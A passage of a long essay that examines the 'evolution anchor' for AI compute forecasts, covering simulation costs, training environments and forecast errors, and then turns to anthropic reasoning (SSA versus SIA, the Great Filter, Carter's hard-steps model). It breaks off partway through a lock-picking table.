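Evolution's total computation is meant as a soft upper bound on what machine intelligence would require. If human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP should be enough. Cotra thought it about 90 per cent likely that this much or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. She could see a case for 75 per cent but not for 50.

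Part of her evidence was AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft using about 10^23 FLOP. Animals together do that much computation in a hundredth of a second, at 10^25 FLOPS. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did to reach each level of ability, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. This is fair evidence that engineers can produce some abilities with far less computation than evolution used. But AlphaStar can only play StarCraft, and it began by imitating recorded human games.

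### Why the bound may be too low

Animals' neurons respond to what the animals sense, so rerunning evolution would require simulating their environment as well as their neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that Cotra's total omits the computation needed to simulate the environment. As examples of how much this might take, Sempere gives the computer game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and a weather-forecasting supercomputer that delivers 6 × 10^16 FLOPS.

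One copy of either would make almost no difference. If the weather computer ran for all 10^16 seconds, it would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's figure. But a weather simulation with grid squares kilometres wide is useless to a worm. There are about two million nematodes for every square metre of Earth's surface, and each has to push through mud, find bacteria and escape predators. If every worm had its own world as detailed as Minecraft, the total would be

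10^21 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^48 FLOP,

or 50 million times Cotra's figure. Neighbouring worms could share a world, which would bring the cost down a great deal. Cotra expects that running an environment will generally be much cheaper than running the AI system in it. That's true when the environment is a body of text, but less obviously so when it is an ecosystem.

The key question is how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, spent about fifteen hours on it and made little progress. They also noticed that an answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because an estimate for the simplest adequate world would rest on speculation about what evolution might have produced in a simpler world, rather than on what it did.

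Ahuja and Schmidt list other people's estimates for simulating the whole Earth. Simulating it molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil's estimate of 10^45 FLOP is the amount of computation that the energy Earth received from the Sun could have powered if every operation had used the least energy that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt redo Erdil's calculation with more realistic efficiencies and get a limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP if living things compute as efficiently as a human brain, or 2 × 10^40 FLOP if they compute as efficiently as a whole human body.

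Both results are slightly below Cotra's, and the agreement is somewhat reassuring. But a brain that does 10^15 FLOPS on 20 watts would need only about 10^27 joules for 6 × 10^40 FLOP, less than a millionth of the sunlight that reached Earth in 600 million years. The calculation must therefore count only a tiny fraction of that energy, so the limit is only as reliable as the estimate of that fraction.

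All of an animal's cells, not only its neurons, process information by switching genes on and off in response to their surroundings. Cotra accepts that for early ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Single cells also evolved for 3.5 billion years before neurons appeared. If each of 4 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells did one relevant operation a second, those years would add about 4 × 10^47 FLOP. Most of what cells evolved in that time, such as ways of making proteins, would be useless in a computer. But some of that computation mattered if Baum is right that early evolution organised genomes so that useful changes became easier to find.

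Luck could raise the total much further. If a fraction *p* of planets like the early Earth produce human-level intelligence, engineers who simulate one planet after another should expect to need about

10^41 / *p* FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt cite a correction for luck of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the total to as much as 10^47 and corresponds to intelligence evolving on one planet in a million. If it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, which Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, no computer would ever be enough. We can't learn anything about *p* from the amount of computation evolution used, because a lucky planet and a typical one could have used the same amount.

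However, engineers could save the simulated planet just before an improbable step and repeat only that stage, instead of starting again from the first neuron each time. If the stage takes up the last hundredth of the computation and the step succeeds once in a million tries, repeating the stage would take about 10^45 FLOP, compared with 10^47 for repeating the whole simulation. But the engineers would have to know which stage to repeat, and they might not recognise it until the step had succeeded.

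### What engineers could leave out

Much of evolution's computation did little or nothing to produce human intelligence. Cotra counts every animal, but only one species at a time was our ancestor. Suppose, for illustration, that this species had a billion members on average and that each brain ran at 10^9 FLOPS. Over 10^16 seconds, their brains would have performed 10^34 FLOP, a ten-millionth of Cotra's total. Some of the other animals mattered as predators, prey and rivals of our ancestors, and each lineage was also a separate chance for intelligence to evolve. But a simulation could reproduce a predator's effect on our ancestors without simulating its complete brain.

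Even the ancestral populations were probably larger than an efficient search would need. Cotra points out that the size of a population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, and nobody adjusted it to save computation. In the earlier beetle example, a useful variant took about 1,390 generations to spread to half of a population of a million. In a population of a trillion, it would take twice as long, and simulating the beetles for that long would take two million times as much computation. A larger population produces more mutations, so it can be worth the extra computation if useful mutations are extremely rare.

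Survival was also a very noisy test of intelligence, since clever animals can die of disease and stupid ones can survive by luck. Suppose 51 per cent of voles with a better brain design survived to breed, compared with 50 per cent of voles with a worse one. An engineer who looked only at survival would need about 20,000 voles of each kind to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. If she tested the voles on mazes instead, and the average scores of the two groups differed by half a standard deviation, she would need only 32 of each kind, reducing the number of animals by a factor of about 600.

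A test can also be much shorter than a life. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could probably judge an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a natural lifetime. A vole that lives for a year is alive for 8,760 hours, and the maze test might take one hour. If both savings applied in full throughout evolution, they would reduce 10^41 FLOP to about 2 × 10^34.

Other inefficiencies in natural selection matter less for this total. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, but an embryo that dies before it has a brain adds almost nothing to a count of brain activity. Selection for resistance to parasites matters mainly because it makes survival a poorer test of intelligence, and the maze test already removes much of that inefficiency. Because some inefficiencies barely affect the total and others overlap, we can't estimate a reduction for each and multiply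 them together. The reduction from the maze test also depends on how well it measures intelligence, and a population bred on mazes may become good only at mazes.

### Designing an environment that rewards intelligence

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that good training environments may be harder to find than computing power. He distinguishes two possibilities: many environments might lead a learning system towards general intelligence by a fairly smooth route, or such environments might be rare, and in most others the system would settle on narrow tricks that work well enough. In the second case, engineers with as much computation as evolution used could still fail because they trained their systems in an unsuitable environment.

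The history of AI gives some support to this worry. Researchers once thought chess would require general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. Each time, they got a program that played the game superbly but couldn't do anything else. Such programs learn what their training rewards, and nobody knows how to reward success on tasks the designers haven't thought of.

Ngo also lists features of our ancestors' lives that may have helped intelligence evolve, including large groups, cooked meat, hunting together, long childhoods, teaching and nimble fingers. If human intelligence needed most of these at once, designing a substitute for them could take a long time. He imagines giving every animal species a brain with as many neurons as ours, without added weight or energy use, while its body stays the same. He expects that after a hundred million years, most species would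 not do advanced mathematics. A solitary hunter, for example, would still have little use for language.

This is a reasonable guess, but the thought experiment limits each species to its own way of life, while engineers can choose any environment. They can also supply language from the start. Evolution faced a circular problem, because speech is useful only if others understand it, and there is nothing to understand until someone speaks. Ngo himself took the breadth of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence that the choice of environment mattered less than he had thought. Training on one simple task, predicting the next piece of text, had given the model some ability at translation, arithmetic and programming.

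Later models strengthen that evidence considerably, but they don't remove the bottleneck. Text works so well as an environment because it contains the results of billions of human lives. AI companies have also had to produce large numbers of practice tasks in subjects such as programming, each with a way of checking the answer. For manual work, it is very hard to build a simulated kitchen in which dough sticks, knives slip and eggs break as they do in a real one.

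### Fifty seconds of evolution

One of the largest published estimates for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 500 times the computation a human brain performs by age 32. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOPS, the world's animals performed that much computation in 50 seconds.

Companies now publish few such figures, and newer models may well have used more computation. The estimates also leave out the many smaller experiments researchers ran to arrive at the design, and those experiments are the closest equivalent to evolution's search. But even if the whole research effort had used a thousand times as much computation as Grok 4, it would have matched less than 14 hours of evolution, leaving a gap of 11 orders of magnitude.

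Engineers needed vastly less than 10^41 FLOP to build AI systems that prove theorems or write programs. An upper bound allows for success with less computation, so these successes don't test 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound. But they are strong evidence against the idea that engineers must match evolution's computation to get similar abilities. That idea could still be true of abilities that AI systems lack, though it has become less plausible for those too, because it was wrong by a wide margin in every case anyone could check.

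The comparison also depends on what counts as a result of evolution, since animals were never selected for solving equations. It would be fairer to compare the computation needed to train a robot to walk over rough ground with the computation needed to evolve legs and a brain to control them. Engineers have trained robots to walk over such ground in simulation with a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP, though people had designed the legs.

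### The computation behind human text

Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains are a product of evolution. A critic may therefore object that the figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 leaves out nearly all of the computation behind its abilities.

Cotra's figures give an idea of how much is missing. A good typist produces about one word a second, and in that second the brain does about 10^15 FLOP. If the training text contains 10^13 words, the writers' brains did at least 10^28 FLOP just while typing it, 20 times as much as the training run. Most authors also spend longer thinking than typing, and they rely on ideas from earlier generations. To be safe, we can count all of the roughly 10^11 people ever born. At 10^24 FLOP each, their brains did about 10^35 FLOP, which is only a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution.

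But evolution produced the brains that did this thinking. A full count of the computation behind a language model's intelligence would include the 10^41 FLOP that evolution used to produce them, and the training run would be a negligible part of the total. The critic is right that training a model with relatively little computation doesn't show that intelligence takes little computation to find from scratch.

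The objection is much weaker against a forecast of what engineers will achieve, because they can use the results of that earlier computation without repeating it. This depends on whether human writing contains enough of what evolution and culture discovered. It evidently does for mathematics and programming, but engineers may have to do more of the search themselves for the manual skills that text barely records.

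The objection would also become more important if progress beyond the best human work required a different kind of learning. AI companies already train models on problems with checkable answers, so that the models learn from their own successes as well as from human examples. This training has clearly improved their mathematics, but it starts with models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it doesn't show how much computation the same ability would take without that writing.

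### Whether biological estimates help with forecasts

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects using biological estimates to forecast when AI will arrive. The essay is an invented dialogue that begins with Moravec presenting his 1988 forecast. He estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations a second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Another character adds up the computation in all brains before modern humans, gets about 10^43 operations, and concludes that AI must be a long way off.

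Yudkowsky answers both in the same way. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, and the amount that AI needs depends on how much its designers understand, which changes from year to year. To forecast the date, we would need to know how fast that understanding grows and how much computation each advance saves, and we can't get either number from biology.

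This is a strong argument against treating 10^13 FLOPS or 10^41 FLOP as the amount that AI will probably need, but a weaker one against treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound. Having twenty watts of power gives an engineer no method for building a mind, but with 10^41 FLOP and a suitable environment she could repeat evolution's method. The known ways of training AI use less than 10^27 FLOP, however, so the bound leaves forecasters with a very wide range of possible dates.

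Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source of people's views on when transformative AI would arrive. Her forecast centred on the early 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds that this now seems about twenty years too late. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model, which the researcher Tom Davidson built from Cotra's. In both models, effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grew about 3.6-fold a year. The actual growth was about 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to rise about 30 per cent a year, but it rose about 200 per cent. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

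The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. Alexander gives it as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one for a brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days barely changes the result. He thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050 but, so far, wrong to expect a completely new approach to make such calculations useless. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power and steadily better use of it, much as Cotra assumed.

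Growth rates matter so much because the anchors are so far apart. Going from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^41 would take about 14 years if effective computing power kept growing 10.7-fold a year, and about 26 years at 3.6-fold. Raising the anchor a thousandfold, the size of the error in Shulman and Bostrom's range, would add only three years at the faster rate and just over five at the slower one. But growth like this can't simply continue. Over those 14 years, the raw computing power used in a training run would have to increase some fifty-million-fold, and the better algorithms that supply the rest of the growth might not speed up a simulation of evolving worms at all. If growth slows well short of 10^41 FLOP, engineers will never be able to repeat evolution's search and will have to rely on the shortcuts that have worked so far.

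## What the fact that we exist can show

The estimates of how much information and computation evolution used all come from one planet where it produced intelligence, so they don't show how often the same search would fail elsewhere. Evolution's success on the only living planet anyone has studied doesn't necessarily mean that failure is rare.

Shulman compares this with the same inference about sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is a good reason to think it isn't. Our own existence doesn't give us the same reason to think intelligence is easy to evolve, because every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers only find themselves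 in places that produced observers.

The bias can be large. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* works out how it distorts a planet's record of disasters. Suppose a disaster strikes half of a thousand planets and sterilises nine in ten of those. Then 500 planets escape and 50 survive being struck. If observers evolve on all 550, only 9 per cent of these planets will have traces of the disaster, though it struck 50 per cent of the original thousand. An observer who judged the danger from her own planet's rocks would badly underestimate it. She would make a similar mistake if she used her own ancestry to judge how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

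Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Hard Intelligence, evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms work, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. The evolutionary argument needs something like Non-hard Intelligence to be true. But civilisations in either scenario would find that evolution had produced them, so it isn't clear that they could learn from this which scenario they were in. Philosophers' two main rules for reasoning about such cases give very different answers.

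### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom explain the rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a separate room, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. The rooms are numbered from 1, and nobody can see into or communicate with another room. One of these people, who knows all this, discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

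The Self-Sampling Assumption, or SSA, is to reason as if you were a random member of the set of actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the group you treat yourself as drawn from, here everyone in the rooms. Before she sees her number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone would be in her position either way. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, she had only a 10 in 1,000 chance. By Bayes' rule,

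P(heads | rooms 1–10) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99 per cent.

The Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA, adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. To apply it, she takes the ordinary probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the number of people whose situation she can't distinguish from her own, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before she sees her number, heads gets 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails gets 1/2 × 1,000 = 500, so the probability of tails is 500/505, or 100/101. Once she knows she is in one of the first ten rooms, only ten people could be in her position after either outcome, so heads and tails each get 5 and she is back at even odds.

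| Rule | Probability of heads before she sees her number | After she finds it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, learning her room number multiplies the odds of heads by 100. The rules differ on whether she should already have favoured tails merely because she exists.

Shulman offers a comparison that makes SIA seem sensible. A radio show flips a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Under SIA, existing is like getting the call. But people who don't get a call can notice that they didn't, whereas someone God never created can't notice anything. Supporters of SSA think this difference matters a great deal.

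### Why SIA almost rules out extreme difficulty

In a universe of a given size, Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10^1000 times as many civilisations as Hard Intelligence, so someone who starts with even odds and uses SIA will conclude that Non-hard Intelligence is about 10^1000 times as likely. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against it would still be 10^976 to one. Shulman and Bostrom remark that such a person should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent. Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument", because it outweighs nearly any starting opinion and nearly any data.

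SIA is much weaker evidence against moderate difficulty. Suppose the hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on one living planet in a thousand. SIA lowers its odds by a factor of only about a thousand, which good biological evidence could outweigh.

SIA also doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because only observers in our situation count. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved within 100 million years, there would be civilisations almost everywhere, but hardly any would have taken as long to appear as ours did. To see how these two effects balance, suppose that intelligence has the same small chance of appearing each year after a planet forms, and that planets stay habitable for 5.5 billion years. The table gives the number of planets where intelligence first appears between 4.4 and 4.5 billion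 years after the planet forms, as it did on Earth.

| Average wait if the planet stayed habitable forever | Planets that ever produce intelligence | Planets per million where it appears as late as on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | nearly all | 5 × 10^-14 |
| 500 million years | nearly all | 27 |
| 4.5 billion years | 71% | 8,300 |
| 45 billion years | 12% | 2,000 |
| 4.5 trillion years | 0.1% | 22 |

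Under SIA, the last column gives the relative weight of each hypothesis. An average wait of 4.5 billion years has the most weight, a few hundred times that of either 500 million or 4.5 trillion years. But it has only four times the weight of 45 billion years, so the late date is quite compatible with intelligence being fairly hard to evolve. These figures come from a model with a single chance event, whereas Carter's timing argument allows for several in a row.

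### The empty sky

Astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. According to Sandberg, the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so if even one star in a billion had a planet that produced an intelligent species, there would be about 250 such species in our galaxy. Some could have arisen billions of years before us, and even a species that travelled slowly could settle the whole galaxy in 50 million to a billion years. If one had settled Earth, humans would probably never have evolved.

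This also affects what someone should conclude from SIA. If civilisations can spread between the stars, the first to evolve take over planets where others would have evolved later. Observers who find an old, empty galaxy around them are then most numerous if intelligence arises in many places but rarely enough to leave most regions empty for a long time. SIA therefore again favours an intermediate difficulty of evolving intelligence.

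Civilisations might also be common but never spread. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a visible interstellar civilisation the Great Filter. The filter might come before intelligence, for example if life rarely starts, or afterwards, if civilisations destroy themselves or can't cross the distances between stars. SIA strongly favours a late filter, because more civilisations then reach our stage. Suppose someone gives a 0.1 per cent probability to a theory with a thousand civilisations per galaxy, none of which spread, and the rest to a theory with one civilisation per million galaxies. The first theory has a billion times as many observers like us, so under SIA it ends up about a million times as likely as the second.

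Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* explicitly models the expansion of "grabby" civilisations, which spread at close to the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. It considers both SIA and SSA, whereas earlier researchers had used one or the other. The earlier estimates of how common aliens are therefore depend on the choice of rule as well as on astronomy.

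Shulman and Bostrom also consider the possibility that advanced civilisations run computer simulations of people who have exactly our experiences, perhaps in enormous numbers. Even someone who thought this very unlikely would find it highly probable after applying SIA, because the simulated people would vastly outnumber the unsimulated ones. The number of simulated people would depend mainly on how much of the universe's computing resources advanced civilisations controlled. A few civilisations that expanded widely could control almost as much as a great many, so beyond a certain point SIA would no longer favour hypotheses on which intelligence evolves more easily. On this view, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10^1000.

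### Why SSA leaves the question open

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the number of civilisations doesn't matter. Under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, every member of the class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Someone who started with even odds between the two therefore still has even odds after noticing that she exists.

Under SSA, we can still learn from traits that a civilisation could do without. Suppose we are undecided whether 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with civilisations like ours also have animals with sonar. Finding sonar on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one, by the same calculation as in God's Coin Toss. This shows only that sonar evolves easily on planets that already have whatever a civilisation requires. Any of those requirements could have been extremely improbable, including the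 first cell, complex cells, nervous systems, human intelligence and even the layout of the Solar System.

One important exception concerns the size of the universe. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, yet they treat our existence as strong evidence against a theory of physics on which observers had only a 1 in 10^30 chance of existing at all. So even without SIA, our existence favors theories that make it likely that anyone exists, but it doesn't further favor theories that predict more people.

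Our existence counts against Hard Intelligence if the universe is small. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the visible universe at about 5 × 10^22. If there were nothing beyond it and every star had one living planet, the chance of even one civilisation arising under Hard Intelligence would be about 5 × 10^-978. Believing Hard Intelligence therefore requires believing that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Bostrom and Ćirković think most cosmologists probably go further and consider the universe infinite.

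Suppose someone starts with even odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence and, independently, between an infinite universe and one no larger than the visible part. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. Our existence eliminates only Hard Intelligence in the small universe. The other three remain equally likely, so the probability of Hard Intelligence falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If she had instead started out nearly certain that the universe is infinite, the probability of Hard Intelligence would hardly fall. She would then need evidence that the selection effect distorts less, such as the timing of the major steps or the number of other animals that became clever.

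### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom and Ćirković. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two, which seem equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since by SIA the second theory is already a trillion times as likely. Bostrom and Ćirković think a rule that justifies the philosopher's confidence must be wrong.

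The physicist Ken Olum defends SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. He accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally likely to begin with, but suggests that they might not be. If a stranger asked for a dollar and promised to give back ten tomorrow, most people would refuse. They would still refuse if he promised ten million, so they must think the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Perhaps a theory should likewise become less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. A theory that describes a universe a trillion times larger would then start out a trillion times less likely, which would exactly cancel its advantage under SIA.

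Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. Simplicity in science means few independent assumptions, and a simple theory can describe an enormous amount of matter. They also change the story so that both theories' universes are the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers in each region. The philosopher now bets ten thousand dollars to win one thousand that the crowded theory is true, and the experiment favors the other theory. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result, but he still puts the probability of the other theory at only about one in a million, and he accepts the same bet again.

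This second version is much closer to the question about evolution. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ on how many planets produce observers, and both are compatible with a universe of any size. Olum's preference for smaller universes therefore doesn't weaken SIA's conclusion about the two hypotheses. A preference for theories with fewer observers would weaken it, but only by undoing SIA.

Shulman mentions collective betting as one reason to accept SIA anyway. Suppose everyone in God's Coin Toss can bet before seeing a room number, winning one dollar if the coin landed tails and losing ten if it landed heads. If everyone accepts, the group wins 1,000 dollars on tails and loses 100 on heads, for an average gain of 450 dollars. People who follow SIA accept, while people who follow SSA think tails has an even chance and refuse. However, this supports SIA only if the group cares about its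 total winnings. Each person wins one dollar on tails and loses ten on heads, so a group that cared about average winnings per person would do better to refuse. Whether to accept may therefore depend more on what the group wants than on how the coin probably landed.

Infinite worlds are a more serious problem for SIA. If we give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes us certain that we live in one. The universe may well be infinite, but it seems wrong to become certain of that without astronomical evidence.

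The certainty that the universe is infinite also undermines SIA's conclusion about evolution. In an infinite universe with life throughout, Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence both produce infinitely many civilisations, so counting observers no longer favours either. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* asks whether there is any principled way to compare such infinities. One could count the civilisations in a very large region and let the region grow, which would bring back the ratio of 10^1000. That seems reasonable, but it is an extra assumption, and SIA depends on it because SIA makes such a universe certain.

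### Whom to count

SSA has its own problem, the Doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković estimate that roughly 70 billion people have been born so far. A random human is a thousand times more likely to have our place in the birth order if there will only ever be 200 billion humans than if there will be 200 trillion. Someone who starts with even odds between these totals should then be 99.9 per cent confident of the smaller one, even without evidence about risks such as wars or asteroids. SIA cancels this shift exactly, because it favours the larger total by the same factor of a thousand. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the Doomsday argument.

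Other consequences seem even odder. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* retells a story of Bostrom's in which astronomers expect dangerous gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent probability. A world government resolves that if a burst happens, it will found enough space colonies to greatly increase the number of humans who ever live. Suppose only one burst is expected and the colonies would increase that number a thousandfold. If the burst happened, people alive before it would be unusually early humans, so under SSA its probability falls from 90 per cent to just under 1 per cent, and the resolution seems to have prevented it.

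Ćirković, who rejects SIA, replies that there is no contradiction, because the probabilities describe people's ignorance and nobody in the story can use the outcome to prevent its cause. The conclusion may be consistent, but it is still hard to believe. The resolution gave the astronomers no new information about the source of the burst, so they have no obvious reason to abandon their estimate.

Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, presents several such cases, all of which put every observer in one reference class. He and Ćirković think the solution is to choose the class more carefully. Observers who live at different times and know different things may belong in different classes. If people alive before the burst put themselves in a different class from the later colonists, living so early is no surprise, and the probability stays at 90 per cent. The Doomsday argument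 fails for the same reason.

But this freedom makes SSA's answer about intelligence depend on the choice of reference class. If the class includes all animals, then under Hard Intelligence almost every member is something like a worm or a fish, on a planet without a civilisation. The share with human-level intelligence is about 10^1000 times smaller than under Non-hard Intelligence, so finding that you are human would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence, much as it is under SIA. If the class is too narrow, relevant evidence no longer changes the probabilities. In God's Coin Toss, if the class includes only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Likewise, if a civilisation's class includes only civilisations on planets with sonar, it can't learn anything from finding sonar on its own planet.

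Shulman's reference class, planets with civilisations, lies between these extremes. It is sensible because it includes roughly those who could ask how they evolved, which leaves out worms. But SSA doesn't require that choice. SIA avoids the problem because enlarging the class gives a hypothesis more observers, and this exactly offsets the smaller share of them who are in our situation.

Neither rule is generally accepted, so Shulman and Bostrom recommend considering the results of both. If someone assumes the universe is infinite, starts with a 50 per cent probability for Hard Intelligence and gives the two rules equal weight, she ends up at about 25 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the starting probability, but the fact that humans exist isn't a good enough reason to dismiss the possibility that intelligence evolved through extreme luck.

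### What rare luck would mean for engineers

Even if human-level intelligence is extremely rare in the universe, that may not make it hard to engineer. Its evolution might require coincidences that engineers with computers and electricity don't need. Sandberg's examples include an unusually stable star, a moon that steadies the planet, a large neighbouring planet that deflects comets and a chemical accident that produces the first cell.

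Suppose one planet in 10^12 produces human-level intelligence. If only one in 10^11 evolves animals with brains, and one in ten of those goes on to produce human-level intelligence, nearly all the luck came before the part that engineers have to reproduce. If instead one planet in ten evolves animals with brains, and only one in 10^11 of those goes on to produce human-level intelligence, good designs for brains may be extremely scarce. Both cases have the same number of civilisations, so neither SSA nor SIA favours one over the other on that basis. To tell them apart, we need evidence about how hard particular evolutionary steps were.

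Luck in the design of the brain itself would matter more, because evolution's success would then no longer show that the problem is manageable. The search would have needed a vast number of planets, and engineers who tried to repeat it would probably fail. They would still have a working brain to study and a great deal of human writing to train on, which might let them reproduce the result without repeating the search.

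Shulman concludes that SIA also makes AI more likely, because if intelligence evolves easily, it is probably easier to design. But according to Shulman and Bostrom, Katja Grace argued in 2010 that advanced AI would help a civilisation travel between the stars. Someone who uses SIA and sees an empty sky should therefore favour worlds where civilisations are common but can't travel, and AI that powerful may be impossible in those worlds. Shulman and Bostrom respond that the possibility of simulations arguably outweighs this, since good AI would make it easier to simulate people in large numbers. Both arguments depend on guesses about civilisations that no one has observed.

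Engineers' results, such as a program proving a new theorem, are good evidence of what engineers can build, even if intelligence evolved by extraordinary luck. Human researchers would have existed whether or not the program worked, so their existence didn't guarantee its success, although it did guarantee that their ancestors had evolved intelligence.

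## What the timing of evolution's major steps shows

Under SSA, someone who knows only that she exists can't tell how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. She may learn more from the dates of evolution's major steps, because a civilisation could find that it appeared early or late in its planet's history. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 1983, Carter used the date of our own appearance to argue that intelligent life is very rare.

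### Carter's coincidence

A star like the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion years, and Carter took this as the time available for evolution on Earth. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years. These two times differ by a factor of about two, but they could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand, because one depends on how fast the Sun uses up its hydrogen and the other on how life evolves.

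Carter asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if planets stayed habitable forever. Biologists can't calculate this, so he considered the whole range of possibilities. If the average were 50 million years, humans should have appeared billions of years ago. If it were close to 10 billion years, the timing of our arrival would be unsurprising, but the average would match the Sun's lifetime only by coincidence. If it were a trillion years, most stars would burn out before their planets produced intelligence, and the inhabitants of the few planets that succeeded in time would find that they had evolved about as late as we did. Carter chose this last explanation.

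The date when humans appeared fits an average time of 10 billion years for intelligence to evolve about as well as it fits an average of a trillion. Carter's preference for the longer average therefore depends on his view that an average close to the Sun's lifetime would be an unlikely coincidence. He rejected a short average because he could think of no reason why evolution would have been delayed, but geologists have since suggested several.

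### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter assumed that the path to humans included several essential steps. Some were easy and happened soon after they became possible. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. If a step has a constant chance λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it happens within a much shorter time *t* is about λ*t*. For *n* hard steps, we multiply these small chances together and divide by *n*!, because the steps have to happen in one particular order:

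P(all *n* steps by time *t*) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

The chance that life on a planet completes *n* hard steps grows as *t*ⁿ, where *t* is how long the planet stays habitable. With three hard steps, life on a planet that stays habitable twice as long is eight times as likely to complete them.

Take three steps with average waits of 100 billion years each, on planets that stay habitable for 5.5 billion years. About one planet in 36,000 completes all three. If the average waits were a thousand times longer, only about one in 4 × 10^13 would. But the λs cancel out if we consider only the planets that succeed. Of those, the share that have finished by time *t* is

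(*t*/*T*)ⁿ,

where *T* is the habitable period. The successful planets have the same pattern of dates in both cases, so their inhabitants can't use the dates to tell how lucky they were. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* criticises Carter for treating the steps as independent when each depends on the one before. Requiring a fixed order makes success rarer, by a factor of 720 for six steps, but it doesn't change this formula.

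On a successful planet, the *n* hard steps fall like *n* points placed at random on a timeline of length *T* and numbered from left to right. The points divide the timeline into *n* + 1 stretches with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The last stretch is the time remaining after intelligence appears.

It seems odd that a very hard step should take no longer than a moderately hard one. Hanson explained this in a 1998 essay by imagining someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. She opens all five in only about one attempt in 10,000. These are the average times in the attempts that succeed:

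| Lock | Usual average | Average when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
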